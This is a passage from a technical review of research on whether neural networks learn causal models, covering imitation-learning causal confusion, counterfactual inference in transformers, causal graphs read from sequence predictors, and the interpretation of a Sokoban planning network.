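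The symptom is that extra information improves a network's predictions of the expert but makes the network act worse. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in several control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. The researchers point to the same pattern in an earlier driving simulation. A network that saw the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 compared with 0.99), but drove about half as far and had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4).

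One method for imitating an expert treats each subset of the inputs as a guess about what causes the expert's actions. It trains a single network that can act using any of these subsets. Finding the right subset takes more than recordings of the expert. The method either asks the expert about situations where the guesses disagree, or tries the guesses out and compares rewards.

A different failure occurs when the expert has information that the network lacks. Suppose an expert gardener can see the air pressure, which stays the same all week. The expert leaves the sprinkler off when the pressure is low and turns it on otherwise. A network that learns to continue the expert's records can't see the pressure, so on Monday it leaves the sprinkler off with probability 0.3, as often as the expert would. But in the records, an idle sprinkler always means low pressure. The network therefore treats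 its own action as evidence of low pressure, predicts rain with probability 0.8 and leaves the sprinkler off for the rest of the week. The correct probability is

P(R = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.31

because the network's choice had nothing to do with the pressure. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed such delusions in networks that predict sequences. Their solution needs an expert who remains available during training, and they concluded that recordings alone are not enough in general.

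Lampinen and colleagues' network did not have this second problem because their expert had no private information. The expert based its choices on the goal and the results of the experiments, and the network received both. Their positive result is therefore compatible with the two failures. Lampinen and colleagues expect networks that also learn by acting to develop more robust causal strategies.

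Later work has narrowed the problem without removing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the expert's previous action. Its remedy needs only recordings, because the misleading variable is known in advance. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer cases, including driving networks that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robots that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Some researchers blame these failures on the difference between the situations the expert faced and those the network gets itself into, rather than on causal confusion. Each case has so far needed its own fix, except for the general but laborious method of asking the expert during training.

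### Counterfactual answers about new systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte studied a network that takes no actions at all. It was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it learned only to predict the next symbol in strings about small SCMs. Each SCM had four variables, which followed the equation

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ

The sum is over variables numbered below j, and Uⱼ is a small random background term. Six of the weights w represent possible arrows and four are constants. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so there are again 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems.

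The network trained on two kinds of string, each of which began with an arbitrary four-letter name for the system:

- A data string listed up to two interventions and one noisy set of values that resulted.
- An inference string listed one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by exact counterfactual answers. These gave the mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had.

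For example, suppose V₂ = V₁ + U₂, and somebody observes V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 2.3. The abduction step gives U₂ = 0.3. With that value kept and V₁ set to −1, V₂ would have been −0.7. Someone who ignored the observation would answer −1.

The researchers picked 1,000 systems at random and left out all their inference strings, so the network saw only data about them. They then tested it on counterfactual questions and compared it with a baseline that gives the same average answer every time:

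| Systems | Average error in the mean: network | Average error in the mean: baseline | Average error in the standard deviation: network | Average error in the standard deviation: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and inference strings | 0.017 | 2.340 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 | 0.001 | 0.156 |

The baseline is easy to beat, so the absolute size of the error is more informative. Numbers in the strings had one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 is equivalent to being exactly right five times out of six and off by 0.1 the other time. The network can't have memorised these answers, because they weren't in the training text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have combined what it learned about each system from data with a method of counterfactual inference that it learned on other systems.

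This is a good argument, but the 1,000 systems were similar to those with inference strings. There are only 3⁶ = 729 combinations of arrow weights, and each occurs in 81 systems that differ only in their constants. The network had to work out from data which arrows a newly named system has, but because the 1,000 systems were left out at random, it had almost certainly seen worked answers for every combination in other systems. Lampinen and colleagues' test was harder in this respect, because it used a causal link that was absent from all the training systems.

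### Reading and changing the encoded weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked inside the network. At the last letter of a system's name, they trained linear probes to read each of the ten weights from the activations. They used 57,049 systems to train the probes and 1,000 others to test them. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracy in four of the twelve layers:

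| Weight | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₁ (constant for V₁) | 49% | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| w₂₂ (constant for V₂) | 39% | 52% | 70% | 62% |
| w₃₃ (constant for V₃) | 34% | 44% | 56% | 43% |
| w₄₄ (constant for V₄) | 34% | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| w₁₂ (V₁ → V₂) | 40% | 60% | 76% | 72% |
| w₁₃ (V₁ → V₃) | 36% | 42% | 59% | 66% |
| w₁₄ (V₁ → V₄) | 35% | 38% | 45% | 64% |
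| w₂₃ (V₂ → V₃) | 37% | 58% | 77% | 67% |
| w₂₄ (V₂ → V₄) | 34% | 44% | 60% | 66% |
| w₃₄ (V₃ → V₄) | 38% | 58% | 69% | 66% |

In layer 1, every probe was close to 33%, so a linear probe couldn't decode the weights from the names. The network assembles this information over several layers. But for the arrows, no probe exceeded 77% in any layer, and the probe for w₄₄ never exceeded 50%.

These low numbers are puzzling because the network's answers were almost exact, and nobody can predict V₄ to one decimal place from a constant that is wrong half the time. The network must get the missing information in some other way. It might encode the weights non-linearly, or look some of them up later, when it reaches the question. It might also encode combined quantities, such as the total effect of V₁ on V₃, which is w₁₃ + w₁₂w₂₃. A list of such totals is enough to predict the result of any single intervention.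 Butkus (2025) reports that the full version of the study also decoded the weights with small multilayer networks. Such probes can find non-linear encodings, but they may do part of the computation themselves.

The editing experiment therefore matters more than the probes. One question gave observed values of V₁ and V₄ and set V₃ to 0.9, in a system with no arrow from V₁ to V₂. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust the activations in layer 3 until the probe read w₁₂ as 1 instead of 0, then let the network continue. Its predictions matched the correct answers for a system with that arrow. A correct edit should change V₂ but leave V₁ and V₃ unchanged, because V₁ was observed upstream of the intervention and V₃ was set. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

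This result meets the strictest of the three standards of evidence, since changing the encoded graph changed the answer as predicted. But the layer is an odd choice, because the probe for w₁₂ was right only 40% of the time there. The edit evidently moved the activations in a direction that affects later layers as intended, but the probe is weak evidence that ordinary inputs differ along that direction. V₃ was also set from outside in this example, so we can't tell from the answer for V₃ whether the new arrow carried V₁'s influence through V₂ to V₃. That would have helped distinguish an arrow in a graph, which should carry the influence onward, from a separately stored effect on V₂, which would not.

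### What the researchers supplied

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's setup greatly simplified the network's task. The text named the variables V₁ to V₄, so the network didn't have to work out what the variables were, as it would with images or ordinary prose. Arrows always ran from lower to higher numbers, so it never had to decide which of two variables was the cause, which is the main difficulty in the garden example (L → B or B → L). With a known order and no hidden common causes, a statistician could recover every weight from passive records alone by regressing each variable on the earlier ones. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the network needs interventions to find arrows.

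The text also marked each intervention with its own symbol, a label that real-world records often lack. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) found that a forecasting network's apparent causal discoveries mostly became less convincing when tested more closely.

In these systems, the background variables always enter the equations as added terms. Experimental data do not establish this, but the network learned it from the worked answers in the inference strings for 58,049 systems and could then apply it to the other 1,000. The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network learned this extra assumption from counterfactual examples.

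The earlier experiments gave their networks different kinds of help. Lampinen and colleagues' network had a separate input and action for each variable, but the causal order changed from episode to episode, so it had to work with arrows in either direction. Dasgupta and colleagues fixed the order but hid a common cause. None of these networks had to produce the equations. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests language models on that task with 1,300 problems about systems of yes-or-no variables. The model sees the results of some interventions and must write a rule for each variable. A program then runs the rules under other interventions and checks the results, so rules written differently get the same credit if they behave the same way.

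### Inferring a hidden common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, examined a simpler system in more detail, with one cause and two effects, like air pressure that moves two barometers. Suppose low pressure has a probability of 0.5 and each barometer is right 80% of the time. The probability of low pressure rises to 0.8 after one low reading and to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 after two. If the two readings disagree, it stays at 0.5.

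They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on three such systems, in which the effects matched the cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each system had its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. The three symbols for a case appeared in random order, so their positions gave no clue to which was the cause. For one system, the networks were never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so they had to carry this inference over from the other two systems. They came fairly close to the correct probabilities, although their errors on these predictions were about ten times as large as their overall average.

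The calculation happened in three steps:

1. The network represented each symbol by its role (cause or effect) and its value, in much the same way for all three systems.
2. An attention layer, which combines information from different symbols, roughly averaged the two effects. Effects that agreed pushed the activations in one of two opposite directions, and effects that disagreed cancelled out. The result showed which way the evidence pointed but not how much there was.
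3. The last layer divided the activations by their overall size. A second effect made the activations smaller, so this division amplified the belief.

In the system with the missing training cases, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the networks were underconfident there.

To test whether the networks used this belief, Mohammadpour and Franke increased or decreased it by fixed amounts and examined two predictions at once. In the barometer example, if one reading has already appeared, the edit should change the predicted pressure and the predicted second reading together. With barometers that are right with probability p, Bayes' rule requires

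2P(second reading low) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P(pressure low) − 1)

For p = 0.8, an edit that raises the probability of low pressure to 0.9 should raise the probability of a low second reading to 0.74. The networks' predictions followed this relationship, most closely in the system with the strongest link between cause and effects. A direction that affected only the prediction of the cause would have failed this test. Ordinary inputs also varied along the edited direction, which they did not do in the false matches that Sutter and colleagues produced.

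The networks therefore reasoned from effects to a cause, which is abduction in the diagnostic sense, using an internal quantity that behaves like a belief about that cause. But the training data contained no interventions, and a chain from one effect through the supposed cause to the other effect would have produced the same sequences. Training therefore gave the networks no incentive to encode a fork, with arrows from the cause to both effects, rather than a chain. Mohammadpour and Franke accordingly say that their set-up can't establish the variable's precise causal role.

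## Graphs read off sequence predictors

Most sequence predictors train on plainer data than the networks above, such as lists of moves, event logs or ordinary text, and their only task is to predict the next item. Several groups argue that a network that does this well yields a causal graph as a by-product.

Much of the evidence comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on game records that listed only the square of each move. It learned to predict legal moves, and they could use probes to read the state of each square from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then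 found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

The edits show that the network uses an encoded board to compute its output. But a board state is only a list of 64 values at one moment. A causal graph would also have arrows to each disc from the moves that gave it its colour, and from the disc to the moves that depend on it. Finding the 64 values does not establish that the network represents any of these arrows.

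### Arrows between moves

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, derive a graph with arrows from a network's attention weights. In an attention layer, the new activations for each item are a weighted average of contributions from that item and the earlier ones:

Z = AV

Here A contains the weights, V the contributions and Z the results. A linear SCM has a similar form. If G contains the strengths of the arrows and U the background variables, then X = GX + U, which gives

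X = (I − G)⁻¹U

The derivation matches V to U and Z to X. It then divides each row of A by its item's weight on itself and matches the result to (I − G)⁻¹. Each entry of that matrix is the total influence of one item on a later one, along all routes.

Suppose that, in a sequence of three moves, the second gives weight 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to itself, and the third gives 0.125 to the first, 0.25 to the second and 0.625 to itself. Dividing each weight by the weight the move gives itself, we get an influence of 0.5 from the first move on the second, 0.4 from the second on the third, and 0.2 from the first on the third. Since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, all of the first move's influence on the third passes through the second. The graph is therefore a chain, with no direct arrow from the first move to the third.

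Real weights rarely give such clean products, so the method calculates the correlations that the influences imply. It then tests whether two moves are independent given some of the others, and removes the link between them if they are. The tests allow for hidden common causes. An arrow can't point from a later move to an earlier one, because attention draws only on earlier moves.

For the first four moves of one real Othello game, numbered from 0, the method gives the arrows 0 → 2, 0 → 3 and 1 → 3. These arrows agree with the rules. Move 0 turns a disc black, which makes move 2 possible, and move 3 is legal only because of the disc colours left by moves 0 and 1.

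These arrows join moves in one particular game, not squares or discs. The last layer of the Othello network has eight attention heads, and each computes its own set of weights, so each game gets eight graphs. The arrows can also mean different things. In a chess example, one arrow runs from White's opening move to a later move it made possible, and another to a reply it prompted.

Rohekar and colleagues also score how clear-cut each graph is. If the weights reflect a definite structure, tests on independent moves should give p-values spread evenly over their range, and tests on dependent moves should give p-values bunched near zero. The score is

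R = H(independent) − H(dependent)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the p-values are.

A network trained on about 132,000 real Othello games was tested on 1,000 sequences of random legal moves. After 15 moves, its next move was legal 88% of the time. The average score was higher for legal than for illegal moves at every sequence length tested, but the difference was statistically significant only for lengths from 15 to 22. Switching off low-scoring heads also reduced legal play less than switching off high-scoring ones.

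The score measures how definite a graph is, not whether its arrows are right. A network with a poor estimate of the board might produce both vague attention and illegal moves, even if it never uses a causal graph. The experiment with the heads shows that the high-scoring heads matter, but it doesn't show that the arrows in their graphs matter. The derivation also depends on matching two equations because they have the same form. Attention weights are never negative, for example, so the matched SCM can't contain a negative total influence, even though one move in Othello can easily rule out another.

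### Testing for arrows with a trained predictor

Math and Lienhart (2026), in *TRACE*, use only a network's predictions. Their data are logs of events, such as the trouble codes that a car records. To test for an arrow from event E to a later event F, they compare the network's prediction of F when E is in the log with its prediction when random events take E's place. If other events come between E and F, the method randomises those too, so that only E's direct influence remains. For neighbouring events, the quantity it estimates is

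I(F; E | past) = H(F | past) − H(F | E, past)

This is how much E reduces uncertainty about F when everything before E is already known. The method draws an arrow if this amount exceeds a threshold.

Math and Lienhart prove that this recovers the right graph under four main assumptions:

- Causes come before their effects, and the log has the events in the right order.
- No hidden common cause affects the recorded events.
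- The network's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones.
- Every real arrow carries more information than the network's errors could produce by accident.

The first assumption determines the arrow directions that observational records alone can't. Suppose a garden log lists each day's pressure, barometer reading and rain, in that order. Once the pressure is known, the reading adds no information about rain, so the method correctly draws no arrow between the barometer and rain. If the log omits the pressure, the probability of rain is 0.66 after a low reading and 0.13 after any other. The reading then gives about 0.21 bits of information about rain, so the method draws a false arrow from barometer to rain. If the log includes the pressure but lists it after the reading, the method draws the arrow from barometer to pressure, which is backwards. Even a perfect predictor would produce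 both errors, so better training can't remove them.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. In simulated logs with 1,000 types of event, its F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found, was 0.91. The best alternative scored 0.69, and a simple threshold on another network's attention weights scored 0.50. The researchers identified the real arrows by randomising events in the simulator and checking what changed. Less accurate networks mostly missed arrows and seldom added false ones. The car logs have about 29,100 types of event and no known set of real arrows to compare against, and Math and Lienhart advise treating graphs from such data as hypotheses for experts to check.

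Later papers broaden the claim. *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph* (Math and Lienhart) proves that training a network to predict better also lowers an upper limit on the error in the graph. *seq2cause* (Math, 2026) extends the method to outcomes such as vehicle failures and concludes: "Every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine." The proof still assumes time order and no hidden common causes.

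Ordinary text meets neither condition for recovering a causal graph of the world it describes. In "the soil was wet because it had rained", the effect comes before the cause, and the writer's knowledge of the weather is a hidden common cause of the words "wet" and "rained". An arrow from "wet" to "rained" could at best describe how the writer produced the sentence.

In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) limit their claim to arrows from earlier to later tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes). They prove that existing algorithms recover a unique causal model from time-ordered sequences that satisfy standard causal assumptions. They then trained transformers on simple random sequences and found that the networks learned the independence relations these algorithms need. The networks did this by ranking the possible next tokens correctly rather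 than matching their exact probabilities, which is a weaker form of accuracy than Math and Lienhart's proof requires.

For continuous measurements, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use derivatives. They prove that a past value xⱼ is a direct cause of the present value xᵢ exactly when

E[(∂ log p(xᵢ | past) / ∂xⱼ)²] > 0

In words, a small change in the past value must change the predicted distribution of the present value. The proof assumes that the network receives enough of the past, that no effects cancel out exactly, that hidden variables create no false links, and that no variable affects another within the same time step. Hourly records of air pressure and barometer readings would violate the last assumption, because the needle responds to pressure within seconds.

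In simulations, this method matched or beat classical methods in most settings and improved with more data, but it produced more false arrows as the number of hidden variables grew. Wang and colleagues also found that the raw attention weights of deep transformers revealed little of the causal structure, while those of one-layer transformers revealed much more. This is a reason to be cautious about graphs derived from attention, including those of Rohekar and colleagues, who run independence tests on the weights instead of reading arrows directly from them.

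Despite the title, the theorem isn't specific to transformers. Wang and colleagues write that "any model that fits the conditional distribution suffices". This is also true of Math and Lienhart's method, which would produce the same graph from a table of correct probabilities. Their result therefore meets only the weakest standard of evidence, that a researcher can compute a graph from the network's behaviour.

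*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) comes closer to showing that a network encodes a graph. In its task, all sequences share a hidden graph whose arrows link positions, but the probabilities along those arrows change from one sequence to the next. The network has to learn which earlier position matters for each later one, then estimate the probabilities from each sequence. If the graph is a tree, training a simplified two-layer transformer provably stores the arrows in the weights of the first attention layer, because the training signal is largest for pairs of positions that are directly linked. The proof covers only this task and a very small network.

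### A positive result that failed its controls

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, began with a result of their own that seemed to support the by-product idea. They trained a network called Mamba to forecast several variables at once, multiplied its output weights by its input weights, and treated the size of each entry in the product as the strength of an arrow:

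S = |W_out W_in|

The result seemed to match the true graphs, and adding data from interventions seemed to improve it further. The researchers then added controls.

A purely linear model of the same size did as well or better on all six simulated data sets, so the network's more complex design did not improve its results. Classical methods did better still on Lorenz-96, a standard set of equations that imitates the atmosphere. The score is the probability that a real arrow ranks above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.72, while a classical method based on independence tests scored 0.99. The Granger test, which checks whether one variable's past improves the forecast of another, scored 0.98.

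The benefit of interventions also mostly disappeared. About 60% of it came from the larger amount of data. The rest nearly vanished when the interventions held a variable at a fixed value, as do(X = x) requires. It remained only when they gave the variable a new random value at every step, and in that case, with 30 variables, the Granger test gained more than the network did.

In a test on climate records, the reference graph itself was wrong at first. Lade and colleagues had counted two arrows between El Niño and another index as real, but the two series are the same physical signal with opposite signs. Removing these arrows moved the Granger test from first place to last and the network from fourth to first. Only three real arrows remained, so they don't treat the new ranking as evidence for the network either.

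They tested one method of reading a graph from a network's weights, and it ignores everything the network does between its first and last layers. So their result doesn't refute the methods based on predictions or derivatives. But their result and Wang and colleagues' theorem both imply that if a linear model yields the same graph, the graph is evidence about the data, not about anything special to the network.

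### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

The by-product argument assumes that good prediction reflects a good model of whatever produced the data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a common test of prediction, checking whether predicted moves are legal, can mislead. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

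The compression and distinction tests therefore use whole continuations instead of single steps. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states. If a continuation is legal after only one of them, the network should allow it only after that one.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "east, north". Some networks trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks through the streets. A score of 1 is perfect in the last two columns:

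| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds current intersection | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with the legal turn that the network rated lowest, only 6% of its routes were valid. With the same replacements, the network trained on random walks still produced valid routes almost every time. Its training data showed which turns are possible, not just which are sensible for a particular destination. Even so, the map that the researchers drew from this network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions.

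Two Othello networks trained by Li and colleagues differed in a similar way. The one trained on random legal games did well on both tests, and the one trained on championship games did badly. Rohekar and colleagues appear to have derived their graphs from the championship network. It is therefore doubtful that the network they used has a coherent model of the game, although some of the graphs may still be correct.

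Another test by some of the same researchers examines what a network learns next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a new task, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The true law is

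F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in five sets of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law.

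This comparison is somewhat unfair because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a sun, so the orbits contain little information about the planet's mass. That could explain why the formulas get the masses wrong, but not why they get the distance wrong, since the network received the positions.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves, which suggests that the networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. This is compatible with the board edits by Li and colleagues, because a network can use an encoded board to predict moves without applying it to new tasks. The errors matter for a planner, though, because two boards that allow the same moves now may call for different moves if the goal is to win.

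### Separate variables without arrows

A causal graph needs separate variables as well as arrows. Training a network to predict the next item in a sequence may encourage it to learn such variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five parallel hidden processes. At each step, they combined the five outputs into one of 432 arbitrary symbols, so the symbols themselves didn't show that they had parts.

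A network could predict these sequences by tracking every combination of the hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions of its activations. It could also track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Both methods predict equally well when the processes are independent. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas tracking every combination would need 135 to reach that share. Each process had its own set of dimensions, at right angles to the others. When the researchers linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy, the networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later.

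Theory also gives some reason to expect networks to represent variables separately. In a simplified setting with yes-or-no variables, a network provably recovers the hidden variables behind its data if it learns many tasks that depend on them and favours functions that combine only a few variables at a time. This guarantee depends on the network's architecture.

Neither result identifies the directed edges of a causal graph. Shai and colleagues tested whether a network represents hidden processes separately, but they did not test whether it represents which process influences which, even in an experiment where each process depended on the outputs of earlier ones.

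## A Sokoban network that plans from both ends

A network that plays Sokoban has to reach a goal, unlike a sequence predictor. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have worked out much of what one trained network does before each move.

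*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its usual version has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run through all three layers is called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per board square. Small tables of weights called kernels update each square's activations from the 3×3 patch around it. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board, and apart from a pooled summary of the whole board, information spreads one square at a time.

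The network learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. It gained points for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and lost a little for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. One of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from extra time to think, and the network did. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and made it stand still for the first six steps of each level, which raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. The gain suggests that the network computes something useful while it waits, but doesn't show what it computes.

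### Reading the plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, which side the player will next enter it from and which way the player will next push a box off it. Each answer is one of the four directions or "never". For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

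The table gives the average F1 score over the five answers for the network's second layer, where 1 is perfect:

| Probe's input | Player's next entry | Next push of a box |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board at the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in the 3×3 patch around it | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board in the 3×3 patch around it | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well helps a great deal on the raw board but hardly at all on the network's activations, so the network has already gathered the relevant information at each square. A linear probe on a small patch of the raw board is a weak baseline, because even an untrained network mixes information from different squares. But the researchers also retrained their probes at intervals during the network's training. The probes' scores rose early on, during the same period that the network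 began to benefit from thinking time, so the architecture alone can't explain them.

If we draw the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target from tick to tick, and several routes often grew at once. Computer scientists call a search from both ends bidirectional.

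Routes that wouldn't work also changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, they led the box along a longer route. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route changed to lead to a different target.

Another experiment tested whether distance matters, as it should if routes grow one square at a time. Each level had a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The obvious first push puts the near box on its target and blocks the corridor. With a two-square corridor, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With a 14-square corridor, it had to stand still for three steps to do as well. The arrows showed a route growing back from the far end, and the first push changed once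 the route reached the entrance.

### Steering the player

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally took the short one. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from random probes:

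| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the edit also changed the rest of the decoded plan, so it did more than force one move. Edits could also improve play. Without extra computing time, the network failed all 200 further levels with a corridor that the player must not block. Adding the right arrow let it solve such levels without that time.

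These levels are simple, and each has two clear routes. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the arrows in hard standard levels. Editing a box's direction produced the intended move 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% if success in any of the three alternative directions counted. Editing the player's direction worked only 7.1% of the time on average. Some of the failures were reasonable, because the edited push would have left the box stuck against a wall. After the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, so it evidently keeps revising its plan as it plays.

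### How the network builds a route

Probes show what the plan contains but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels store the plan, so they could read it without probes. A strong activation in a "box right" channel at some square means the network will push a box right from there. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store future moves of the boxes, the player or both. Most of the other 37 mark objects, select the next move or have no clear meaning.

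They tested this classification by erasing what a channel carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

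The researchers then examined the kernels that connect these channels. The network builds a route as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate a few squares next to them in the path channels. These are the beginnings and ends of possible routes.
2. Extension kernels spread the activation to neighbouring squares, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
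3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from passing through them. Targets stop it from running past them.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the negative value there spreads back along it through the same extension kernels and erases it.
5. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually wins.
6. Other kernels turn the box's route into moves for the player. For example, the player must stand above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies "box down" into a "player down" channel one square higher. Further channels pick out the next move.

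The competition in step 5 applies only to short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves. Long-term channels can store a different direction for the same square, so the network can plan for one box to move right across a square and another to move down across it later.

### A backward chain on a small board

The level on the left is a simplified illustration, with a player P, a box B, a target T and walls #. The board on the right shows the finished route for the box:

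```
     a  b  c  d  e          a  b  c  d  e
1    #  #  .  .  #     1    #  #  .  .  #
2    P  B  .  .  #     2    P  →  →  ↓  #
3    #  #  #  .  #     3    #  #  #  ↓  #
4    #  #  #  T  #     4    #  #  #  T  #
```

Starting from the target, the backward kernels build the route in this order:

| Square | Stored push | Where the push would put a box |
|---|---|---|
| d3 | Down | d4, the target |
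| d2 | Down | d3 |
| c2 | Right | d2, where the route turns |
| b2 | Right | c2 |

The chain has now reached the box, and from b2 onward it gives the pushes right, right, down, down. From d2, the kernel for going straight would also extend the chain upward to d1. That branch runs into the wall above the board, so a negative value removes it. A forward chain from the box would store "right" at b2 and c2. It would also suggest "right" at d2, but a wall blocks that push, so the network keeps "down" there. In the real network, the two chains grow at the same time and meet in the middle.

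Taufeeque and colleagues traced a longer dead end in a 20×20 level. The backward chain went straight past a junction, turned at one wall and stopped at another. Negative values then spread back to the junction, and the other branch grew and connected with the chain from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the last wall positive, the chain continued through the wall and the network never found the right route.

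They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was disappearing next to a negative value. Making that value positive saved the neighbouring part in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other.

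Understanding the kernels also helped the researchers fix a failure. On boards much larger than the 10×10 ones used in training, activation faded as a route grew, and the chains never met. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by a constant, the activation lasted longer and the network solved a 40×40 level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and describes a run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop.

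### Part of a transition model

The extension kernels encode how each push changes a box's position. In a causal graph with separate nodes for each time step, a box's next position would have arrows from its present position and the player's push. The kernels contain much of the equation for that node, in which "right" moves the box one column and "down" moves it one row, unless something is in the way. The network learned this part of a transition model just from training on rewards. The researchers found it in the weights, whereas the theorems on goal-conditioned agents show that a researcher can compute transition probabilities from an agent's choices.

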